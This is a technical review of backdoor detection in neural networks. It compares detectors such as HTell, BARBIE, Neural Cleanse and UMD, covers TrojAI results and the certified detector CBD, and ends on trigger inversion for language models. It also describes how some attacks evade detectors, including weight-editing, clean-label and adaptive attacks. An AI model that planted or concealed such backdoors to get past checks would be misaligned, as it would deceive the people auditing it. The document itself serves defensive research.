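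$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\text{std}(\text{scores of all classes but the top one}),\; \tau\big)}$$

where *s* is a class's total. If *Z* is above 3, the top class is the suspected target. The calculation takes about a minute per network and needs no data.

The method works well for WaNet and BppAttack. For WaNet, the correct class stood out over a wide range of thresholds and numbers of layers. SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, was often borderline. The method failed completely on patch triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues found a likely reason when they traced the backdoor direction through the layers. WaNet, BppAttack and SSBA make small changes that the network can detect in each square separately, and their signal reaches the extra vector early. The signal of a fixed patch reaches it later, so the first layers may contain no direct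 push towards the target.

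## Which methods find the right class most often, and at what cost?

Yu and colleagues tested HTell, which feeds random features into a network's head, against seven other detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. HTell found the most backdoors, raised the fewest false alarms and took about a hundredth of a second per network. The strength of this evidence depends on how they set up the comparison, which included no method that traces paths.

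### One benchmark, seven detectors

The only method in the table below not yet described is *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the idea that a backdoored network's latent features differ measurably from a clean network's. For each class, BARBIE creates two sets of artificial latent features, one resembling the normal features of a clean network and the other exaggerating the abnormal features of a backdoored one. It then calculates a relative competition score, which measures how strongly one class's features dominate the network's output. BARBIE flags the network if a class is unusually dominant, but it doesn't identify the target class. Like FreeEagle, it needs no images and works only on the later layers.

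Each cell shows the true positive rate and the false positive rate in percent, then the average time per network. The column headings give the numbers of backdoored and clean networks. Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The average-weight test is the last-layer detector of Fields and colleagues.

| Method | MNIST (20, 20) | CIFAR-10 (210, 77) | GTSRB (840, 91) | Tiny ImageNet (280, 44) |
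|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 100 / 0, 231 s | 52.8 / 18.2, 377 s | 54.2 / 12.8, 4,230 s | 61.1 / 15.9, over 24 h |
| FeatureRE | 75.0 / 0, 282 s | 27.6 / 11.7, 355 s | 38.9 / 12.1, 2,676 s | 69.3 / 15.9, 14.1 h |
| FreeEagle | 35.0 / 10.0, 6 s | 25.7 / 16.9, 66 s | 43.8 / 12.1, 274 s | 15.7 / 6.8, 1,778 s |
| MM-BD | 60.0 / 22.7, 2 s | 31.9 / 26.0, 16 s | 40.4 / 15.4, 65 s | 20.0 / 15.9, 1,810 s |
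| BARBIE (verdict only) | 95.0 / 15.0, 91 s | 86.2 / 62.3, 177 s | 86.7 / 61.5, 3,626 s | 92.1 / 68.2, 5.3 h |
| Average-weight test | 15.0 / 45.0, 0.14 ms | 52.4 / 7.6, 0.18 ms | 65.2 / 22.0, 0.20 ms | 42.5 / 4.5, 0.37 ms |
| HTell | 100 / 0, 1.3 ms | 98.1 / 3.9, 8.5 ms | 99.0 / 1.1, 13 ms | 99.3 / 0, 15 ms |

(The eighth detector, DF-TND, found fewer than 10% of the backdoors.)

False positives matter a great deal when backdoors are rare. Over all four datasets, BARBIE flagged 87.9% of backdoored networks and 59.1% of clean ones, while HTell flagged 99.0% and 1.7%. At these rates, if 1 in 100 networks in a public repository had a backdoor, only about 1.5% of the networks BARBIE flagged would be backdoored, compared with about 37% for HTell.

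### How far to trust the table

HTell's developers ran this comparison on networks they had trained themselves. They re-tuned the other detectors' thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture, which is fairer than using thresholds published for other networks. But they had about 150 clean networks for 20 combinations, so each threshold was based on only seven or eight. The other detectors in the table had overall false positive rates between 12% and 59%. At HTell's rate of 1.7%, they would probably have found even fewer backdoors, and HTell's lead would have been larger.

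The published table gives *Neural Cleanse* an overall true positive rate of 47.19%, which must be wrong because it is lower than the method's rate on every dataset. Averaging the four datasets' rates, weighted by number of networks, gives about 56%. The CIFAR-10 rate of 52.78% doesn't match any whole number of networks out of 210, but it does match 95 out of 180, so the test probably covered six of the seven architectures. For the other six methods in the table above, the overall rates are consistent with the rates on each dataset.

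For GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, Yu and colleagues saved time by having *Neural Cleanse* and FeatureRE search only for a trigger to the presumed target class. Neither method had to pick the target out of 43 or 200 classes, so those two columns are little evidence of how often they would have found it. The running times still seem to be for full searches, because *Neural Cleanse* took about 38 seconds per class on CIFAR-10 and is unlikely to have needed 4,230 seconds for a single class on GTSRB.

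The choice of attacks and competitors also affects the comparison. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks cover ten attacks in equal numbers, and most do not use a simple patch, which puts *Neural Cleanse* at a disadvantage. FeatureRE flagged 75 of 80 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in its developers' tests but only 58 of 210 in this benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out newer reconstruction methods such as BAN, which found far more backdoors than FeatureRE in its developers' tests. HTell's lead over the best reconstruction methods is therefore unknown.

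BARBIE had a high true positive rate, but it also flagged more than half of the clean networks. Yu and colleagues suspect that clean networks trained from different random starting points vary too much for its score. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label attack, reports the opposite result from running BARBIE's official code on 200 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. BARBIE flagged 7.3% of the clean networks but only 2% of the backdoored ones. The target class's score averaged about 0.51, within the normal range for clean networks.

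Clean labels alone do not explain that failure, because in Yu and colleagues' tests BARBIE flagged 85 of 88 networks backdoored by four other clean-label attacks. It also flagged 9 of the 30 clean networks in those tests. Its alarm level seems to transfer poorly from one collection of networks to another.

HTell cannot always identify the target class either. Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not make one class stand out, so Yu and colleagues used a variant that compares a network's responses with the average for clean networks. It flagged 86 of the 88 networks with clean-label backdoors and 693 of the 700 with all-to-all backdoors, but it detects only whether a network is backdoored. The normal version identified the right target in 87 of 88 networks backdoored by two attacks that vary their patches to avoid detection.

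### What determines the running time

Trigger reconstruction repeats the same calculation many times. Its running time is roughly

$$\text{time} \approx S \times T \times n \times c$$

where *S* is the number of searches, *T* the number of optimisation steps per search, *n* the number of images per step, and *c* the time to run one image forwards through the network and then backwards to get the gradient. A method that searches once per class has *S* = *K*. A pairwise method has *S* = *K*(*K* − 1), which is 1,806 for 43 classes and 39,800 for 200.

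The 90 pairwise searches that Xiang, Miller and Kesidis ran on CIFAR-10 took 698 seconds, or 7.8 seconds each. At that speed, searching every pair would take 3.9 hours for a network with 43 classes and 3.6 days for one with 200, even if the images and the network were no larger.

Path extraction should take less computation than reconstruction, provided that the software is efficient, because it needs only one traced pass per input and no search. For a network with 200 classes, reconstruction with 1,000 steps per class and 100 images per step takes 20 million forward and backward passes. Building class paths from 100 images per class takes 20,000 traced passes. In the software of Gan and colleagues, a traced pass took about 51 times as long as a prediction, so the 20,000 passes would take as long as about a million predictions, at most a twentieth of the work of reconstruction. But at the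 24 seconds per image that Zhao and colleagues measured, the same job would take more than five days.

HTell avoids almost all of this work, because its probes pass through the head alone and cover every class at once.

The times in the benchmark fit the formula fairly well. GTSRB has 4.3 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and FreeEagle and MM-BD took 4.2 and 4.1 times as long on it. Tiny ImageNet has 4.7 times as many classes as GTSRB, but MM-BD took 28 times as long on it and FreeEagle 6.5 times as long. Tiny ImageNet's images are larger and its networks include a vision transformer, which raises *c*. This slows MM-BD more because each of its steps runs through the whole network, while FreeEagle uses only the later layers.

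Using fewer steps can reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues kept BARBIE's number of steps fixed while testing it on larger networks. Of 48 backdoored networks at each size, BARBIE flagged 44 ResNet18s, 22 ResNet34s and 13 ResNet50s, while HTell flagged at least 44 at every size. Yu and colleagues suggest that BARBIE needs more steps on larger networks, which would make it slower still.

Published times for the same method can also differ widely. Yu and colleagues cite more than eight days for *Neural Cleanse* on a 250-class network, or over 46 minutes per class. The paper that introduced the method reports 14.6 seconds per class on its largest dataset. Running times depend on the network, the images and the settings, so only times from the same experiment are worth comparing.

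### Is HTell 30,000 times faster?

Yu and colleagues report that HTell is more than 30,000 times faster than representative gradient-based detectors, and the average times in the comparison support this. HTell took 12.34 milliseconds per network, while MM-BD, the fastest of the gradient-based detectors, took 411.7 seconds, about 33,000 times as long. FreeEagle took about 44,000 times as long as HTell, BARBIE about 495,000 times and FeatureRE about 977,000 times.

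These averages depend mostly on Tiny ImageNet, which accounts for a fifth of the networks but 90% of MM-BD's total time. The table shows each detector's time on two of the datasets as a multiple of HTell's.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 1,900 | 118,000 |
| FreeEagle | 7,800 | 116,000 |
| BARBIE | 21,000 | 1,260,000 |
| FeatureRE | 42,000 | 3,320,000 |

HTell takes 8 milliseconds to check a single ten-class network and MM-BD takes 16 seconds, but at that scale accuracy matters far more than the difference in speed. Speed becomes important when checking thousands of networks or using weak hardware. HTell took 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. The average-weight test is faster than HTell, at 0.22 milliseconds, but found only 58% of the backdoors.

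Detection times also leave out preparation. HTell's settings came from 570 calibration networks. Training them one after another would take about eight days if each took 20 minutes, as a CIFAR-10 network did in CEPA's tests. MM-BD could scan about 1,700 networks in that time. As originally published, it uses a p-value to decide whether to flag a network and needs no calibration networks. A defender who already has HTell's settings for the right architecture doesn't need to train the calibration networks.

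### TrojAI: independent tests of detection

The TrojAI programme tested detectors built by teams other than its organisers. According to Reese and colleagues, it created 19,264 networks for its rounds, about half of them backdoored. The teams received some labelled networks for training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran their software on hidden networks. The teams could not see the results for individual networks as they worked or adjust the software by hand.

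The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid this penalty, so the organisers switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a backdoored network scores higher than a clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Neither cross-entropy nor AUC measures whether a detector named the right target class.

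Reese and colleagues list trigger-reconstruction scores for 17 rounds, more than half of the total. The table shows the AUC for the seven rounds with images. The first team was from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, the second was led by the research institute SRI International, and the third was from Indiana University Bloomington. A dash means the list has no score for that team.

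| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

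The best score was at least 0.86 in every round, but Indiana's results show that two methods of the same type can differ greatly on the same networks. The best scores in the language rounds were between 0.92 and 1.00. The scores in two cybersecurity rounds were 0.99 for classifying Android apps and 0.71 for network traffic.

SRI also scored 1.00 in two rounds with agents trained to move around a simulated world, but these scores probably shouldn't count as successes for trigger reconstruction. The method described for those rounds measures how small changes in an agent's observations affect its decisions and does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

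These results also relied on more labelled networks than a defender would usually have. SRI's image detector, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several candidate triggers, favouring those that form a single connected shape. It then passes their size, colour, shape and success rate to a classifier trained on labelled networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks. The public training sets for the three image rounds from August 2020 to February 2021 each contained more than 1,000 networks.

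### Weight analysis beat reconstruction in some rounds

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers on a network's weights or on simple statistics of them, such as each layer's mean and largest value. The linear version learns which weights best separate clean from backdoored networks. In the image-classification round of September 2022, it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction tied at 0.96 in the first object-detection round. In the second, reconstruction reached 0.93, the best weight-based result was 0.75, and the linear method did little better than guessing.

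Reese and colleagues point out that the first object-detection round used two architectures and one dataset, while the second used more of both. This may explain the reversal, because less variety helps a classifier trained on similar networks. Weight analysis also benefits when all the networks start from the same pretrained weights, because the classifier can compare each network with those weights.

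Networks trained from scratch are harder because the same neuron can end up in a different position each time. On one set of handwritten-digit networks, the linear method's AUC was only 0.54. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87, because sorting removes the effect of a neuron's position. But on networks that shared a pretrained starting point, sorting discarded useful information, and one ResNet result fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

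Once trained, a weight classifier is usually fast. One based on weight statistics took 9 to 50 minutes to process a whole round, except for an object-detection round that took 34 hours. Trigger reconstruction had to be redesigned to meet TrojAI's time limits. In the first object-detection round, existing scanners such as ABS and *Neural Cleanse* averaged 50 hours per network, and the limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds. It first selects the most suspicious pairs of source and target classes, then focuses on the boxes in the image whose confidence in the target class is unusually high.

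The Purdue team also used a network's internals to check reconstructed triggers. Their method, Ex-Ray, finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes. Swapping these neurons' values between images of the two classes should also swap the network's answers. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that distinguish normal images of the source class from the same images with the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger probably imitates a natural feature of the target class, and Ex-Ray rejects it. Adding this check raised the overall accuracy of *Neural Cleanse* by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%. Internal analysis therefore seems able to improve reconstruction by removing false alarms, even if it doesn't find the target by itself.

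### The limits that TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" of the competition, especially as the networks grew larger. But they say it relies on the trigger being consistent and small in terms of the features it changes. The method can fail when several triggers lead to the same target, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. It also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning.

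Weight analysis becomes less accurate on large networks, where a backdoor can spread over many small changes. It needs a varied collection of labelled networks, and an attacker can alter the weights to evade it. It also gives a defender less evidence, because it produces a probability instead of a trigger the defender can test.

Both approaches produced false alarms and overfitted throughout the programme. Some clean networks had natural weaknesses that behaved like backdoors. NIST and its partners tested how well detectors generalised by running submissions from each of three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although some teams' later submissions generalised better. One team's early submissions to the February 2021 round did very well on the public training networks but poorly on the hidden ones,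 a clear sign of overfitting. The evaluators did not find that repeated submissions had led teams to overfit to the hidden test set.

### No large test compares path tracing with reconstruction

The HTell benchmark includes no path-tracing method, and TrojAI did not score target classes. No large independent test has run path tracing and trigger reconstruction on the same clean and backdoored networks and counted how often each identifies the right target.

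The closest available comparison is in the CatchBackdoor paper, where CatchBackdoor and UNICORN both found every backdoor. This shows that a method guided by paths can find many kinds of backdoor that *Neural Cleanse* misses. It doesn't show whether CatchBackdoor or UNICORN is more accurate overall, because the comparison wasn't independent and included no clean networks.

CatchBackdoor raised no false alarms in its separate test on 50 clean networks, but a detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean networks on average would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

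CatchBackdoor also uses its paths to generate a trigger, so its results do not show how well a defender could find the target by comparing class paths alone. CPBD is designed to do that, but Zhao and colleagues give no detection rates for it. The topological detector of Zheng and colleagues does not identify the target class.

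## When do the methods fail?

Each family of detectors assumes a backdoor changes a network in a particular way. Trigger reconstruction assumes the target class has an unusually easy trigger. Path analysis assumes the backdoor runs through neurons and connections a defender can distinguish from normal ones. Detectors that probe the head, such as HTell, assume the target class takes up more of the latent space than it should.

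An attack can break one of these assumptions without breaking the others. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten attacks changed the image, the latent features and the individual channels of a network. Attacks with a small effect in one place often had a large effect in another. The table shows how five complications affect each family of detectors.

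| Complication | Trigger reconstruction | Path analysis | Head probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several target classes | Too many small triggers for one to stand out | CatchBackdoor missed an attack that could reach any class | A variant of HTell flags the network but names no class |
| One source class | Needs a search for each pair of classes | The topological detector worked but names no class | FreeEagle found fewer backdoors |
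| Clean-label poisoning | The trigger may be large | The search may end on the wrong path | A variant of HTell flags the network but names no class |
| Few poisoned images | *Neural Cleanse* still found most patches | ABS failed at 11%, CatchBackdoor worked at 1% | HTell found 90% of backdoors at 1% |
| Edited weights | Little evidence | One attack uses a single channel per layer | HTell found 103 of 104 backdoors |

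### When no class has an unusually easy trigger

The anomaly index compares each class with the others, so it works poorly when several classes are targets. Xiang and colleagues tested their detector UMD on attacks in which one trigger sends each source class to its own target. The table below shows the percentage of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that each detector flagged, with 20 networks per column.

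| Detector | One target | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 55 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| ABS | 90 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| K-Arm | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| UMD | 90 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 |

*Neural Cleanse* flagged 40% of the clean networks in the same experiment, so its results with several targets are no better than guessing. K-Arm did better, probably because it searches pairs of classes. Unlike UMD, K-Arm and ABS also had labelled networks for setting their thresholds.

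UMD reconstructs a trigger for every pair of classes, then checks whether the triggers transfer. For a pair *a* and another pair *b* with source *s*_b and target *t*_b, it computes

$$T_{ab} = \frac{1}{|D_{s_b}|}\sum_{x \in D_{s_b}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\delta_a(x)) = t_b\big]$$

where δₐ applies the trigger found for pair *a*. Suppose an all-to-all attack turns 3s into 4s and 4s into 5s. A trigger reconstructed from the 3s should then also turn 4s into 5s, because the attacker used one trigger for both pairs. A natural resemblance between 3s and 4s would not have that effect.

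UMD selects a group of class pairs whose triggers transfer well to each other and poorly to the rest. It then tests whether this group's triggers are unusually small compared with the others. In an all-to-all attack on ten classes, the backdoor accounts for only ten of the 90 pairs, which leaves 80 as a baseline. When Xiang and colleagues left out the transfer test and looked for outliers among all the pairs, they flagged all ten clean networks as backdoored.

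In the all-to-all networks it flagged, UMD identified 98% of the true pairs on CIFAR-10 and 65% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It assumes that all pairs share one trigger. Reese and colleagues list the opposite case, in which several triggers lead to one target, among the weaknesses of reconstruction.

Comparing classes also fails when there are only two. The median then lies halfway between the two patch sizes, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and never reaches 2. Qiu and colleagues gave this proof in their 2022 evaluation of *Neural Cleanse*, ABS and MNTD. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) avoids the problem by judging each class separately, using a measure of how well triggers transfer and a threshold derived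 from theory, so it can also handle several target classes.

In the same evaluation, *Neural Cleanse* was unreliable on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues used a small patch trigger to backdoor four large architectures, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, and trained a clean network to match each backdoored one. *Neural Cleanse* classified both the backdoored and the clean network correctly in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both in two combinations and neither in the other five. As the networks got deeper, the reconstructed patches looked less like the trigger and more like the target class.

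MNTD did even worse. It was right about half the time with its threshold set on its own training networks. Qiu and colleagues judged *Neural Cleanse* the most robust of the three. These results predate detectors such as BAN, so they don't show whether depth is a problem for newer reconstruction methods.

Clean-label attacks can violate the assumption that triggers are small. Tajalli and colleagues added up the pixel changes that each trigger makes to a CIFAR-10 image when the attacker uses it on the finished network. The total was 13 for a BadNets patch and 542 for Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The larger total does not prove that reconstruction would fail, because a smaller trigger may still activate the same backdoor.

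Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, weakened backdoors until Neural Cleanse, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor all missed them. FreeEagle's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.51 to 0.22, and they counted any score below 1 as undetected. But FreeEagle as published also flags unusually low scores, so a score of 0.22 may still risk detection.

### When the backdoor has no route of its own

Tajalli and colleagues also measured how much the trigger changes the output of each channel in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the largest change was 413 for DFBA, which edits the weights directly, and between 2 and 15 for the nine attacks that train the backdoor into the network.

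DFBA puts the backdoor into one channel per layer, which should make its route easy to recognise unless the defender combines the channels in a way that hides it. When Tajalli and colleagues averaged a related measure over the whole layer, DFBA scored 10.2 and BadNets 16.2. A comparison of class paths could likewise miss a single channel among hundreds.

A different measure gives an upper limit on how strongly any channel can amplify its input. It was 6.1 in a clean network and 17.8 with DFBA, but 3.6 with Grond, a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the weights. A defender looking for unusually influential channels would therefore find the Grond network less suspicious than the clean one. Narcissus, another clean-label attack, scored 7.4, so clean labels alone do not explain Grond's low value.

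The effect of light poisoning is less clear. Qiu and colleagues suspected that it spreads a backdoor over many neurons, which would explain why ABS missed backdoors at a poisoning rate of 11%. Measurements by Tajalli and colleagues provide indirect evidence against that suspicion for some attacks. They planted BadNets, Blend and DFST backdoors in networks for four datasets, at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. In ten of the 12 comparisons, the most affected channel changed more at the lower rate, but one strongly affected channel doesn't rule out many weakly affected ones.

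Some lightly poisoned networks had backdoors that rarely worked, so failing to flag them is a minor error. For example, when 0.3% of the training data was poisoned, BppAttack's success rate on Tiny ImageNet was under 5%.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, designed a method to break the assumption that a backdoor takes a separate route through the network. It raised the average survival of eight backdoor attacks against eight defences from 39.10% to 62.45%. Those defences try to remove a backdoor, so the result doesn't show how much harder the target class would be to find. CatchBackdoor's tests against informed attackers used only small patches, so they provide little evidence on this either.

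### When the target class's region is not enlarged

Yu and colleagues tested HTell on a wider range of attacks than anyone has used to test a path detector. They tested different poisoning rates with eight patch triggers and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 48 backdoored networks each detector flagged at each rate, and how many of 60 clean networks it flagged.

| Poisoned share of training images | HTell | Average-weight test | BARBIE | MM-BD |
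|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 32 | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 46 | 40 | 26 | 18 |
| 10% | 48 | 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Clean networks flagged | 1 | 9 | 18 | 25 |

This test helps to show whether HTell detects only the extra training images that poisoning gives the target class. At 1% poisoning, the target has only about a tenth more images than any other class, yet HTell found 43 of the 48 backdoors, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain most of its success. The test did not go below 1%, although a BadNets trigger worked on every CIFAR-10 image with only 0.3% poisoning in the networks of Tajalli and colleagues.

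On the two attacks with varying patches, Adaptive-patch and LOTUS, HTell named the target class of 87 of 88 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. The average-weight test found 43 of the 44 Adaptive-patch backdoors but only 6 of the 44 LOTUS backdoors. MM-BD found 5 of the 88 backdoors. BARBIE flagged 87 of the backdoored networks, but also 41 of the clean ones.

HTell did equally well on backdoors made by editing weights. It found 39 of 40 made by flipping a few bits and all 64 made by DFBA, with no false alarms in either test. The bit-flip result is not surprising, because such attacks usually change the final layer. DFBA edits a route through the whole network, but Yu and colleagues think it also enlarges the target's region before the head. MM-BD found only 2 of the 64 DFBA backdoors. The average-weight test found all 32 in ResNet18 but only 1 of 32 in VGG16, whose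 head has several layers.

A backdoor can leave a mark in the head even if the attacker never modifies the head. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues put the backdoor in a pretrained backbone and then trained a new head on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. HTell found 119 of 120 such backdoors and flagged none of 60 clean networks, although it needed new thresholds for this kind of network.

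If every class is a target, no region has to be larger than the others. The variant of HTell that flagged 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors wrongly flagged only 8 of 210 clean networks, but it cannot identify which source class leads to which target. In the clean-label test, it wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean networks. Its failure to name the target class matters more there, because a clean-label backdoor has a single target. None of HTell's tests covers a trigger that works on only one source class.

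When Yu and colleagues designed an attack against HTell itself, HTell's detection rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. Feeding the probes in one layer earlier brought the rates back to 92.1% and 89.3%. This recovery shows that the signal had moved, but a defender may not always be able to find it, because an attacker who expected the change of layer might prepare for that too.

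### Removing one trigger can leave others

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can retrain the network to ignore it, but Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this may not remove the backdoor. A network turns many different images into similar latent features, so other changes to an image, which they call alternative triggers, can have the same effect as the original trigger.

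Researchers first measured the average shift that the original trigger causes in the latent features. In one BadNets network, moving the features of clean images 60% of the way along this shift raised the target class's average probability from 7% to about 90%. They then searched for other image changes that move the features in the same direction.

The alternative triggers often still worked after repairs that stopped the original one. The table gives success rates in percent on CIFAR-10 networks. BAN here is the repair method that accompanies the BAN detector, and NAD retrains the network to imitate a cleaned-up copy.

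| Repair | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21 | 74–87 |
| NAD | 7–10 | 63–85 |

Retraining on images with the original trigger and the correct labels had a similar result. The original trigger almost stopped working, except in the input-aware attack, but many of the alternative triggers still worked.

The alternative triggers differ from image to image, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary adversarial perturbations. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate does not prove that a change uses the backdoor, so they also consider the direction of the shift. They have not yet produced a single alternative trigger that works on many images.

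Alternative triggers help a defender who wants to identify the target class, because they all lead to the same class and the search only has to find one of them. This would explain how *Neural Cleanse* could identify the right target with patches that looked nothing like the real trigger, and why the real trigger could survive a repair based on such a patch. The identified class is therefore more reliable than the reconstructed trigger. A defender who distrusts every prediction of that class is protected against all of its triggers, including any that would survive training the network to ignore one of them.

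Even when a backdoored network has many triggers, a defender can't find the target class simply by seeing which wrong answers are most common. Abad and colleagues perturbed images just enough to cause any wrong answer, without choosing a class. The target class was among the least common results, and for WaNet on CIFAR-10 it accounted for about 1% of them. This also complicates the idea that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region, since a region can be large in latent space and still be far from most real images.

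### CBD: a detector with a guarantee

Detection rates describe only the attacks researchers have tried. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) developed a detector guaranteed to catch any attack that meets certain conditions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. They reason that a practical trigger has to survive small disturbances, so the network should also assign the target class to most images close to a triggered one. If the trigger changes the image only slightly, some of these nearby images are also close to the clean original.

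CBD takes one clean image from each of the *K* classes, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the network gives each answer. Its statistic, the local dominant probability, is

$$s = \max_i \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P\big(f(x_k + \varepsilon) = i\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here *x*ₖ is the image from class *k* and σ sets the noise strength. With four classes, *s* is 0.25 if the noise never changes the network's answer. If the noise sends 40% of the noisy copies of the other three images to class 4, then *s* is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4, or 0.55, and class 4 is the suspected target.

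To decide whether *s* is too high, the defender trains clean networks on a small set of trusted images and calculates the same statistic for each. CBD reports a backdoor if the suspect network scores higher than nearly all of the clean ones. Xiang and colleagues used 50 or 100 clean networks, but ten worked almost as well.

Let *s** be the score that a network has to exceed to cause an alarm. Xiang and colleagues prove that CBD will detect a backdoor if

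$$\Delta < \sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(1-s^*) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\big]$$

Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the *K* images, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. For each triggered image, the network assigns some share of its noisy copies to the target. The robustness π is the lowest of these shares. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, *s** = 0.4 and π = 0.95, CBD is certain to detect any trigger with Δ below 1.90. If π is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.51.

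The guarantee does not mean that a network that passes the test is clean, because the defender does not know Δ or π. It also does not cover a trigger that works on only one source class, since π would then be close to zero for the other classes. Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or targets. CBD can neither certify nor detect WaNet, whose warps stop working when there is noise. (A defender could exploit that weakness by adding noise to every input.)

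The table shows the percentage of backdoors that CBD detected and the percentage that the theorem guaranteed it would detect, with 20 networks per trigger and dataset.

| Trigger | Traffic signs, detected | Traffic signs, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, detected | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 90 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| Chessboard | 95 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 95 | 35 | 60 | 40 |

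The guarantee covers nearly all the chessboard triggers, which are faint, but few of the patches, which change a small number of pixels a lot. For comparison, the BadNets patch of Tajalli and colleagues had a Δ of 2.84 on CIFAR-10.

These results come with more false alarms. To make CBD more sensitive, Xiang and colleagues ignored the highest 20% of the scores from their own clean networks. With many such networks, this raises the theoretical limit on the false positive rate from 5% to 24%. The measured rate was 25% on CIFAR-10 and zero on traffic signs. When they kept all the scores, there were no false alarms on either dataset, but CBD detected only half of the patches on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed detection of only 5%.

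Class imbalance did not explain the high scores. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean networks on the same number of house-number images for each digit, and another 20 with 4,400 extra images in one class. The average score was 0.445 with balanced classes and 0.429 with the extra images.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some planted backdoors escape every efficient detection method, even one that uses the network's full description. Such backdoors would have to fall outside CBD's conditions, perhaps because their triggers do not survive noise.

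## Do the methods work on language models?

Researchers have adapted trigger reconstruction fairly successfully to text models that pick from a short list of answers. But a language model usually writes freely, so the target may be a phrase, a topic or a kind of behaviour, and the defender has no fixed list of classes to work through as with an image classifier. The search also differs because it can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts but can change text only by whole words or pieces of words.

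### Searching through words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gradient descent can change a pixel's brightness in small steps, but no series of tokens leads gradually from "tell" to "ask". Trying every combination is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

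Some words are also natural evidence for a class. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes even a clean model towards "positive", so a search that rewards any push towards a class will find such words first.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, address both problems for language models used as classifiers. The prompt contains a film review *x* and an instruction *i* that asks whether the review is positive or negative. For a candidate trigger *z* and class *t*, they calculate an average margin, using probabilities instead of logits:

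$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_{-t}} \big[p(t \mid x,i,z) - p(y \mid x,i,z)\big]$$

*D*₋ₜ is a small set of clean examples from the other classes, and *y* is the correct class of *x*. The search scores every single token and keeps the best 20. It then adds every token in the vocabulary to each of these, tries every order, and again keeps the best 20. With 58,000 tokens, a search for triggers of up to three tokens scores about 5.9 million candidates per class instead of 195 trillion. But it can miss a trigger whose words have no effect until they all appear together.

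To avoid mistaking words that naturally suggest a class for triggers, Li and colleagues first used the model before fine-tuning to measure how strongly each token suggested a class. They excluded about 3,100 tokens for "positive" and 3,000 for "negative". They also penalised candidate triggers that produced internal activations similar to those of clean examples from the class.

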